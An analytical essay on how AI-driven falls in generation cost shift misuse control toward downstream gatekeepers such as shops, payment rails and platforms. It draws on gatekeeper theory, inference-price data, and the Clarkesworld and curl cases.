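# Where Control Points Move When AI Generation Becomes Cheap

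## What a control point is and what makes one effective

A control point is a step that an activity must pass through, where someone can observe, limit or stop it. Examples include a passport check and a bank's approval of a transfer. The organisation that operates a control point is its gatekeeper. According to *A Framework for Identifying Internet Information Gatekeepers*, Kurt Lewin coined the term "gatekeeping" in 1947 to describe how a wife or mother decided which foods reached the dinner table. Legal scholars later applied the term to accountants, lawyers, network operators and others whose ordinary work lets some things through and keeps others out.

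Control points matter more when production becomes cheap. Generation cost is the cost of producing one more usable item, such as a book, song, image or message. Generative AI has brought it close to zero for many kinds of item. Someone who wants to fill a shop with worthless books no longer has to write them or pay a writer, but still needs a shop to list the books, customers to find them and a bank to receive the money.

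### One book, from chip to payout

A language model can write a short health guide in an afternoon, and the person named as its author can sell it on Amazon. The advice may be sound or invented.

The chain begins with chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and TSMC, which Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) place far upstream in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure come next and rent out computing capacity. Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to build models from large amounts of data (training) and to run the trained models to produce output (inference). Any of these companies could in principle stop the guide. The chip maker can decline to sell, the cloud provider can end a contract, and the model provider can close the author's account or train the model to refuse the request.

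"Upstream" is relative in this literature. Cen and colleagues call one organisation upstream of another when it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, so a cloud provider is downstream of Nvidia and upstream of OpenAI. The line is easier to draw for a single item, such as a book. Steps before the book exists (chips, models, access to models) are upstream, and steps after that (delivery, ranking, payment) are downstream.

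The author can also avoid the model provider by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. There is then no account to close, and no one else oversees what the model writes.

The author next uploads the book to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service. Amazon's *Kindle Direct Publishing Terms and Conditions* (2024) allow the company to check an author's identity, limit each author to one account at a time, and give Amazon sole discretion over which books to accept. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* also require authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, even if they edited it heavily afterwards, but not about AI that only helped them refine or check their own writing. Amazon uses software and human reviewers to enforce the guidelines, and authors can appeal against a removal.

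Once a book is on sale, readers still have to find it. Amazon runs the store's search and recommendations, and its terms don't require it to market a book or even offer it for sale, so it can make the book hard to find without removing it. When a customer buys a copy, the money moves through payment rails, which are the card networks, banks and processors between customer and seller. Those companies can also refuse to serve a seller.

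The last step is the payout, the money a platform pays to the people who supply its content. Here it is a royalty, which Amazon pays about 60 days after the end of the month in which it reported the sale, according to its page *When will I get paid?*. The author of a copy sold on the first of March is therefore not paid for it until about the end of May. In the meantime, Amazon can look at refunds and complaints. It can permanently withhold the money if it finds fraud, and an author whose account it closes for breaking the content rules forfeits all unpaid royalties.

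Amazon is thus the gatekeeper at several consecutive steps, but it has different information at each. At upload, it has the text and the author's details. By payout, it also has a record of who bought the book and what happened afterwards.

### Bottlenecks and prohibitions

A scarce step is not necessarily a control point. Cen and colleagues describe bottlenecks and chokepoints as arising where a small number of actors control the flow of an asset, and advanced chips are an obvious candidate. But a chip maker that supplies a cloud provider learns nothing about the health guide, and could stop it only by cutting off the provider's other customers as well. For this kind of misuse, chip supply is only a bottleneck, because nobody there can tell misuse from legitimate use. It could be a control point for a secret attempt to train a very large model, because the seller would learn something from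 the size of the order.

Users understand best what they will do with an AI system, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but no single actor has a complete picture. Placing every duty on one company would make it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

A legal prohibition differs from a control point because there may be no one in a position to apply it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation for image generators. People who run an open-weight image model on their own hardware are outside the account moderation of a hosted service, which leaves only the model's licence, the limits of the hardware and the law to constrain them. The same reasoning applies to a model that writes text. Its licence can forbid fraud, but the licensor is not present to enforce the terms when someone runs the model.

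Copyright went through a version of this in the 1990s. Before computer networks, mass copying required a large investment in equipment and distribution, so major infringers usually needed a business model. Networks made the same volume of copying possible through small favours between friends and strangers. The US Congress responded with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which let prosecutors charge individuals who shared protected works without seeking a profit. In *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, the Internet law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2006) observes that the law could not return copying to its earlier level without a matching investment in enforcement, and regulators looked for intermediaries instead.

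### Kraakman's conditions

Gatekeeper theory is older than the commercial Internet. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He was mainly interested in white-collar crime. A company that wants to deceive investors needs an accountant to approve its books. An accountant who refuses can stop the fraud, so the law threatens both with liability.

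Kraakman did not think this was always worth doing. He set four conditions, which Zittrain reproduces and which come to the following:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have no private incentive to stop it, or too weak a one.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
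4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

He also counted the burden on innocent third parties, because honest customers find it harder to deal with a gatekeeper who has a duty to be suspicious.

Kraakman described three kinds of gatekeeper. The bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as Amazon does when it closes an account. The chaperone knows a client well enough to monitor and influence what the client does. An editor at a traditional publishing house, who works with an author for a year, is closer to this type. The whistleblower only alerts the authorities, which fits Kraakman's own definition of a gatekeeper poorly because a person can report a client and keep serving them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules,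 that would require gatekeepers only to report their suspicions to regulators.

Defenders of any such scheme have to show that putting pressure on a third party works better than putting it directly on the wrongdoer or the wrongdoer's employer. That comparison depends on many facts that lawmakers rarely have.

### Zittrain's points of control

Kraakman's accountant is an obvious control point, but a network has several possible ones, and the choice among them affects how well a control works and who else it hurts. *Internet Points of Control* (Zittrain, 2003) divides the journey of data into five phases: the source, the source's Internet service provider (ISP), the "cloud" of interconnected networks in the middle, the recipient's ISP, and the recipient.

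The source is the party most clearly responsible, but it may be anonymous, abroad, or one person among thousands doing the same thing. Its ISP is easier to find and can close the account, but the source may then move to a more obscure host, which everyone else can still reach easily. Filtering software on the recipient's computer works only if the computer's owner wants it.

That left the recipient's ISP, which earlier regulation had mostly ignored. ISPs have equipment and assets within reach of local courts, and few of them were large. The ten biggest in the United States took more than 66% of the market by revenue in 2000. Pennsylvania had just passed a law requiring ISPs to block child pornography within five business days of a notice from the state's attorney general. Zittrain thought a refined version of this approach could succeed where others had failed, though he was uneasy about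 it. ISPs blocked sites by numerical address, which unrelated websites can share, so blocking one site could also block others. Blocking lawful activity along with the targeted misuse is called overblocking.

His later article examined what happens when a control point disappears. Online intermediaries already handled the data as part of their business, so regulators could enlist them. Newer file-sharing programs connected users directly, often with no central website to sue or shut down. Zittrain expected injured parties to turn next to software authors and demand programs that their makers could recall or alter after installation. Open-weight models raise a similar problem. No hosted account is involved, so anyone who wants to stop the health guide has to press the developer before it releases the model, or the shop after the author has finished the book.

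### Five questions for any control point

Governments usually act on the companies that run a network rather than on the network itself. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, therefore asked who can directly control the Internet, what options those actors have and how others can influence them. His questions, Kraakman's conditions and Zittrain's comparison of phases yield five tests. The tests leave out Kraakman's first condition because it concerns the misconduct and would be the same at every control point.

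1. How few gatekeepers are there? A rule that ten companies must follow is easier to write, monitor and enforce than one for ten thousand. Spam researchers found an extreme case in payments, where three banks handled the money for nearly all the advertised goods in their sample. A small number also concentrates power, since a mistake or a bad policy at one company then affects a large share of lawful users.

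2. How costly are they to replace? Replacement cost is the money and time a blocked actor needs to find a substitute for the service it lost. If it is low, the result is displacement, the move of blocked activity to another provider, channel or country. Suppose a seller's account earns $20 a day and lasts 30 days before the shop closes it. The account brings in $600. If a new one costs $50 and two days of lost sales, each closure costs the seller $90, and the seller carries on. Cheap generation makes this worse, because filling the new account with new books costs almost nothing. A slow payout helps, because a shop that closes the account before paying leaves the seller with no income to set against the $90. Fewness alone does not settle the matter: there may be only one shop worth selling in, but a banned seller who can rejoin it under another name has replaced what was lost. Amazon's terms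 forbid this, and the ban is only as good as its identity checks.

3. Can they see the misuse? Amazon has the full text of the health guide. A card network typically sees a merchant, an amount and perhaps a pattern of refunds, and a chip maker sees none of this. Some misuse is visible only in bulk, as when one account uploads hundreds of similar books, so a gatekeeper with a view of the whole account may notice what a reader of any single book would miss.

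4. Can they separate it from lawful use? A gatekeeper may see everything and still judge badly. Imagine 10,000 new books, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a filter that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest books. It stops 90 frauds and 495 honest books, so about 85% of the authors it blocks have done nothing wrong. Human review and appeals can rescue many of them, at a price that rises with the number of uploads. AI authorship is no shortcut here, since Amazon permits AI-generated books and a machine-written guide can be accurate.

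5. Do they have a reason to act? A shop loses customers if bad books crowd out good ones, but it also earns money on each copy it sells. Where private incentives are too weak, the law or a business partner can add to them, and badly designed liability can do the opposite. In a 1995 case a New York court held the online service Prodigy to the strict standard of a publisher, because it screened what its users posted. Four years earlier CompuServe had escaped liability for a newsletter on its service, because a court believed it did no screening. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might now prefer to become more passive. Congress soon gave online services broad immunity from such claims, which removed the penalty for screening and, for defamation, most of the legal pressure to screen at all.

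## How far generation costs have fallen, and what effort used to screen out

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of input when it opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020. By February 2025 Google was charging $0.10 for the same amount of input to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much more capable model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calls this a 600-fold decline.

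Token prices are only part of generation cost. One model may need ten times as many tokens as another to finish the same job, and a cheap model may not be able to do it at all.

### Measuring the price of a capability

Researchers deal with this by holding performance fixed. They choose a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and look for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date.

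Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. Epoch AI fitted a line through the cheapest models between those dates and found that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold per year. For other benchmarks and scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls all began after January 2024.

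Estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI compared prices per token and left out reasoning models, which write long intermediate working before they answer and so use far more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running each model through the whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by their price at the time. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and about 12-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems, which they summarise as 5 to 10 times a year. For software engineering, their central estimate is a 4.7-fold fall, but they had only 13 data points and the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so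 the data are consistent with no fall.

The measured decline also depends on the score chosen. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Token counts probably don't explain the whole gap between the two research groups' estimates, because Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the total cost of running the tests and found similar declines.

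Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figures, estimating in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that costs fall very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. It treats the earlier series as weak evidence because that series omitted reasoning models and developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. In one of its newer examples, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, a newer model needed 5 million, though its tokens were more expensive. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

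Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the price of access to AI models, adjusted for quality, fell 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. They built a hedonic price index from the model versions sold on OpenRouter, where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every major company. Statisticians use such indexes for goods like computers, whose quality changes from year to year. A regression estimates how much of each price reflects capability, speed and other features, and the remainder is the price at constant quality.

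Prices of versions already on sale barely moved, and a usage-weighted index of continuing versions rose by about 11% a year. The fall came from new versions that offered more for the money. Someone who stays with the same model therefore saves almost nothing, but switching on OpenRouter only requires changing one string of text. Buyers took much of the gain as better quality, so the average price they paid per token fell by only 17% a year.

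In Du's data, list prices in the cheapest tier of models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices followed no steady trend. But Du sorts models into tiers partly by price, so a capability that becomes cheap enough drops out of the expensive tier and no longer counts towards its average.

### What a $10,000 job costs later

Suppose a job costs $10,000 today, for example 100,000 personalised messages at ten cents each. The table gives the cost of the same job in later years if prices keep falling at a constant rate and the buyer always moves to the cheapest model that can do it.

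| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (Zhang and colleagues) | $2,900 | $841 | $244 |
| Fivefold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | $2,000 | $400 | $80 |
| Tenfold (Gundlach and colleagues, high end) | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Fiftyfold (Epoch AI, median) | $200 | $4 | $0.08 |

The wide gap between these estimates matters little to someone deciding whether to flood a shop or an inbox, because even at the slowest rate in the table, a message costs about a quarter of a cent after three years. The price decline could slow. Epoch AI points out that very small models may never make capable agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models trained to imitate larger ones.

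All of these rates are for language models. Songs, images and video have no equivalent of a mathematics test with right answers, so the table can't be used to estimate their prices. For songs and self-published books, the effect of cheap generation is easier to see in the number of uploads.

### What has stayed expensive

Always using the best available model gets more expensive each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model on their benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because frontier models are larger and use more tokens per answer. High prices may therefore hold back misuse that depends on the newest capability, but only briefly, since open-weight models tend to follow the frontier within a few months to a year. These prices don't hold back filler books and form letters, which never needed the newest capability.

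Making text easier to produce does not give readers more time either. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that the average coding job in a large sample from Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short remote jobs, drew 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert infer from clicks and rankings that the number an employer seriously considered rose only from about 12 to about 17, so most of the extra applications got no serious consideration.

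Reputation on such a site consists largely of ratings from employers who hired the worker and paid for finished work. Opening an account may be free, but a worker has to complete a hundred jobs to earn a hundred good ratings. Sellers need a merchant account to take card payments, and a bank or payment processor still decides whether to accept them, even if a language model has polished the application.

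### Effort as a signal in job applications

Readers also used the effort of writing as a filter. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence gave the standard account, in which a signal is informative if people who have a quality can produce it more easily than people who lack that quality. A programmer who understands a job can write a specific proposal for it in a couple of minutes, while one who doesn't needs longer or sends boilerplate. Even an employer who doesn't care about the prose will therefore tend to hire better programmers by favouring specific proposals.

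Galdin and Silbert tested whether this held on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT. They studied about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs worth $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them. A language model scored how well each proposal fitted its job post, using nine questions such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. Proposals that nearly copied the same worker's other applications got no credit for tailoring. They also used click records to measure the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

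In that earlier period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Workers who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals, and the time they spent predicted whether they would complete the job successfully. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same difference in score was worth only about $15. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones tended to take less time. Scores also no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well.

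Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by building a model of the market from the earlier data and then removing written proposals from the model. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so competition on price alone favoured the less able. Average wages in the simulation fell by 5%.

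The simulation describes a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers in 2024 were still paying something for a good one, so the 19% and 14% are better read as an end point than as a measure of what had already happened. The overall loss is also small, about 1% of the combined gains to workers and employers. Workers bear the loss, while employers come out roughly even because they pay less for the weaker people they hire.

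### Clarkesworld closes its doors

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* normally receives about 1,100 submissions a month, according to Quartz. Anyone could submit, but writing a story took long enough to keep most opportunists away. The exceptions were mainly plagiarists, whom the editor, Neil Clarke, could easily spot and ban. He calls them a minor nuisance in *A Concerning Trend* (2023).

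ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. By the middle of February 2023, 38% of that month's submissions to the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had ended in a ban. On 20 February, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and the editor, Neil Clarke, stopped accepting new ones. By then the magazine had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, according to NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023).

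Clarke found the machine-written stories easy to reject, though he suspected that a few had got past him. The problem was their number, because somebody had to look at each one, and at the rate of growth he expected twice the usual volume by the end of the month. He also noticed that magazines with short submission windows or lower rates had less of a problem, because websites and channels promoting ways to "write for money" steered people towards magazines that were always open and paid well. The people sending the spam hoped to be paid, and ChatGPT removed the work that would previously have deterred them.

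### curl stops paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over networks. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, which for years ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. A convincing report used to require some understanding of the code. During 2025 the project received a growing number of reports that looked detailed and described flaws that did not exist.

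LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, lists what Stenberg tried. He added a form asking reporters to declare any AI use, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. At the end of January 2026 he gave up and ended the bounty.

The number of reports then dropped substantially. Stenberg was unsure why, because he had also moved reporting from HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, to the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub lacked features the project needed, so curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026).

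The reports came back too, at about double the 2025 rate. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk reports had stopped, and 15 to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the surge in junk. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters appeared to be using AI.

The end of the bounty cannot explain all of this, because AI tools for finding bugs were improving at the same time, and maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Removing the money may have discouraged people who sent in anything that might pay, but it did not keep the volume down. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day. At the spring rate of confirmation, that is about five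 real vulnerabilities a month to fix.

### What replaced the effort filter

Clarke considered screening submissions with software that detects machine-written text, but found that the tools missed some of it, wrongly flagged human writing, and were too expensive for short fiction magazines to build into their submissions process. One company was selling detection while also helping authors avoid it. For curl, even a perfect detector would now be useless or even harmful, because it would reject good machine-written reports along with bad ones.

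Employers on Freelancer.com relied less on tailored cover letters and more on reputation after the site launched its AI writing tool in April 2023. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the site. After the launch, the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the five months they observed.

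That is reassuring about the market as a whole, but less so about who gets the work. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other characteristics visible to employers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that proposals had revealed. An employer who relies on them screens for ability much less precisely and favours established workers over newcomers, who need a first job to get a first rating.

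Clarke foresaw the same problem in publishing. He worried that editors would raise barriers for new and international authors if they invited only authors they knew, blocked people who hide their location, or excluded whole regions with a high share of fraudulent submissions. Some of this has since happened. Wild House Publishing (2026), a small press, describes a wave of closures after *Clarkesworld*'s and a shift among editors towards submitters they already trust. Clarke planned to reopen within weeks but expected to have to close again. In Marketplace's *what happens when robots write sci fi*, he said "We're never going to beat this" and compared his position with that of people who work on spam filters and credit card fraud.

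Stenberg's wish list for a reporting platform includes limits on how often someone can submit, a minimum account age, and a record of how reporters have behaved towards other projects. These account controls would make it harder to replace a banned account, which took almost no effort when he tried bans alone. They would do little about a large number of honest and competent reporters.

The curl project has resorted to rationing to deal with that problem. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, a break that Stenberg announced in advance in *curl summer of bliss*. Since 26 October, it has told people to file flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The private queue is now only for flaws that are high or critical, or whose severity the reporter is unsure of.

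## The argument that oversight must move away from production

When effort stopped filtering submissions, *Clarkesworld* and curl both fell back on something they still controlled, which was whether to accept submissions at all. A general argument about misuse follows the same reasoning. If making an item costs almost nothing, oversight should concentrate on the steps that an abuser still has to go through. The argument has six premises:

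1. Generation cost used to limit misuse.
2. It no longer does.
3. Misuse still needs other steps that remain scarce, such as delivery, a shop listing or a card payment.
4. Few enough gatekeepers hold those steps for rules to reach them.
5. Those gatekeepers can tell misuse from lawful use.
6. The actors they block cannot cheaply go elsewhere.

Premises 1, 2 and 6 are empirical, and whether they hold may depend on the kind of misuse. Premise 3 is partly a matter of definition, because selling fake books requires a sale but harassing someone does not. Premise 4 combines a count with a judgement about how many is few enough. Premise 5 becomes empirical only after someone has decided what counts as misuse, and people disagree about that.

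Even if all six are true, they show only that control at later steps can work. The claim that oversight *must* move also requires control over production to work worse. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for that claim in essays since 2023.

### The profit condition

Much misuse is a business, and a business of this kind makes money only if

expected revenue per item > generation cost + distribution cost.

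Expected revenue is an average over all items, including the many that nobody opens or buys. Distribution cost covers everything needed to put an item in front of people, including fees, accounts and replacements for accounts that a gatekeeper closes.

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a scheme that expects two cents from each item.

| Situation | Generation cost | Distribution cost | Profit per item |
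|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive generation | $0.50 | $0.01 | −$0.49 |
| Cheap generation | $0.001 | $0.01 | $0.009 |
| Free generation | $0 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Cheap generation, one more cent of distribution cost | $0.001 | $0.02 | −$0.001 |

When the cost of generating an item falls from $0.50 to $0.001, a scheme that lost money becomes profitable. Further changes in generation cost matter little. Making generation free would add only $0.001 to the profit per item, and doubling its cost to $0.002 would still leave a profit of $0.008. Adding one cent per item to the cost of distribution, however, would eliminate the profit.

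A gatekeeper can add that cent by closing accounts. If a new account costs $50 and lasts for 5,000 items, it adds one cent to the cost of each. If it lasts for 50,000 items, it adds only a tenth of a cent and the scheme stays profitable, so how quickly accounts are closed matters as much as what a new one costs. A filter reduces revenue instead. With cheap generation, the scheme stops being profitable once the filter removes more than 45% of items, because the average revenue per item generated then falls below the $0.011 cost.

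The condition also covers a government that runs a propaganda campaign at a loss, if the value it places on reaching people is counted as revenue. It hardly applies to someone who wants to humiliate one person and needs neither customers nor a large audience.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for downstream defence

Whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on information the model that wrote it does not have. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or opening a dangerous file. In their small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as ordinary work emails often do. The danger is in the attachment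 or the linked web page, which the attacker never has to show the model. A developer therefore could not make a model refuse every phishing email without also making it refuse to write ordinary emails.

Their disinformation example has the same structure. Even if a developer built a model that never wrote anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts on social media had about 50 times the effect of false ones.

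They conclude that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which have improved over a couple of decades of use against human attackers.

Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), applies the argument to a whole attack. An attacker might use AI to scan social media profiles, choose targets, write to them and exploit the passwords they give up. According to the essay, none of these tasks is malicious in itself, and only the attacker's own software connects them. A model could judge requests better if it had access to a user's personal data, but that would create new security and privacy risks. The essay also opposes nonproliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, partly because a defence that depends on a few closely held models fails badly if one of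 them leaks.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. They also accept that refusals deter casual abusers, and that a company hosting a model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging a single request. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), objects to blanket statements that rule out one level of intervention, and Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions bring their position fairly close to his.

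The exception for account histories deserves more weight than the essays give it. A model provider that sees one customer request 500 urgent messages to 500 bank clients may have better evidence of the scheme than any one recipient's email filter. The provider can see these requests only if it hosts the model.

### Weighing misuse against use

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) offer a way to compare interventions at different steps. Nearly anything that hinders misuse also hinders lawful use, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. To assess an intervention, they multiply two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of lawful use. The targetedness ratio is the share of that harm the intervention removes divided by the share of the lawful value it destroys. If the product is above 1, the harm prevented is greater than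 the lawful value destroyed, before counting the expense of running the intervention.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model's lawful uses are worth $100 million and its misuse does $1 million of harm, for a value ratio of 0.01. A block on whole categories of request removes 90% of the harm and 5% of the lawful value. Its targetedness ratio is 18, and multiplying the two ratios gives 0.18, so the block does more damage than it prevents. A filter at the point of delivery removes 50% of the harm and 0.1% of the lawful value. Its targetedness ratio is 500 and the product is 5, so the filter is the better choice even though it stops less misuse.

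Anderljung and Hazell expect later interventions to generally score better, because the people who run them know more about what an actor has produced and how the actor is using it. But the value ratio can reverse the ranking. If the misuse did $1 billion of harm, the blunt block would score 180 and prevent $400 million more harm than the filter, while losing $4.9 million more in lawful value.

### Did production costs ever limit misuse?

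The first premise fits magazine submissions and bug reports better than it fits political misinformation. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that similar content for each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. For instance, an impersonator could have replaced the cloned voice of President Biden that told New Hampshire voters by telephone not to vote.

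These estimates are for single items. At $200 each, a thousand different versions of a fake would cost $200,000 without AI, so production cost could still have limited a campaign that needed many versions. The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read, and most went unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little misinformation, while a small and very active group, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, seeks it out. More supply would matter only if many people wanted false stories and could not find them, and Simon and colleagues see no sign of that. Higher-quality misinformation would not make much difference either, because reliable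 news is so much more common. To tip the balance toward misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. They add that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concludes that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted, and that politicians' own willingness to mislead mattered more. Simon and Altay treat attention as the main bottleneck, since voters already receive more messages than they can read. They acknowledge that conversations with language models can change people's minds on several subjects, including conspiracy theories. But researchers paid participants to have those conversations, and getting voters to sit through one costs more than conventional campaigning.

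Simon and Altay made the original claim with a third author, and Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted a small effect in advance. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) provides more independent evidence. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. The people working against propaganda had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few.

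That agrees with the prediction, but Daepp and colleagues dispute the usual explanation that quality, cost and distribution held deepfakes back. Indian creators worried about the law and their reputations, so they often made their use of AI obvious or used it to praise a candidate. The interviewees also described uses that a count of deepfakes would miss, such as translating a message into many languages or rewording it many times so that it seems to come from different people. Interviews can establish that people use these methods, but they can't measure the effect on voters.

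Rewording is a problem for the demand argument. Several of the Taiwanese interviewees were less concerned about any particular lie than about efforts to make a view look more common than it is. If readers treat the number of people who seem to agree as evidence, supply matters even when each post gets almost no attention. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* summarises a warning that coordinated AI personas could fake public consensus. The warning is a forecast, so it doesn't overturn the record of 2024, but that record contains few tests of it. Faking a consensus would also require a great many accounts that look genuine, which are still scarce and controlled by platforms.

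The demand argument does not apply to commercial misuse. Many people want a health guide, and a worthless one can take sales from a good one even if nobody wants bad advice.

The second premise is the least contested, at least for routine text that doesn't need the newest models.

### What remains scarce, and who can see it

In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and anyone could have made it with older software. In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan attribute its spread to verified Twitter accounts. The account that posted it had a blue check mark and so looked like a news organisation, and other verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers repeated it. The hoaxer needed an account that looked credible,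 and Twitter had recently made those cheap and easy to get.

The same essay identifies fake intimate images and cloned-voice scams as two harms that don't require scale. They differ in what can still be controlled. In one voice scam, an employee who believed he was following his boss's instructions transferred 220,000 euros to a foreign bank account. The scammer needed only one victim, but still needed a telephone call and a bank transfer, so the third premise holds. Someone who threatens a person with a fake intimate image may need only a way to send the threat.

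The number of gatekeepers depends heavily on the harm, and Kapoor and Narayanan's version of downstream defence does not rely on there being few. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they criticise nonproliferation for depending on a single chokepoint and recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society. For cyberattacks, that includes schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which cannot currently defend themselves. Asking three banks to stop serving a seller leaves few gatekeepers to supervise, an advantage that resilience gives up. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have underinvested in resilience, which they attribute to the difficulty of coordinating so many decision-makers. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly observe that societies adapt to new risks partly on their own but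 usually need deliberate planning.

The fifth premise is where cheap generation most weakens downstream control. Filters often catch misuse because its products resemble each other, but a language model can make every copy different. In their 2023 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expected this to help phishers only slightly, if at all, because email filters also examine the sender and the link or attachment that the attack needs. Daepp and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI gave propagandists a real advantage in evading detection by people and algorithms. The two claims are compatible because a phishing email needs a dangerous link or attachment, whereas a political post can achieve its purpose with words alone, which leaves a platform to judge the account and its behaviour.

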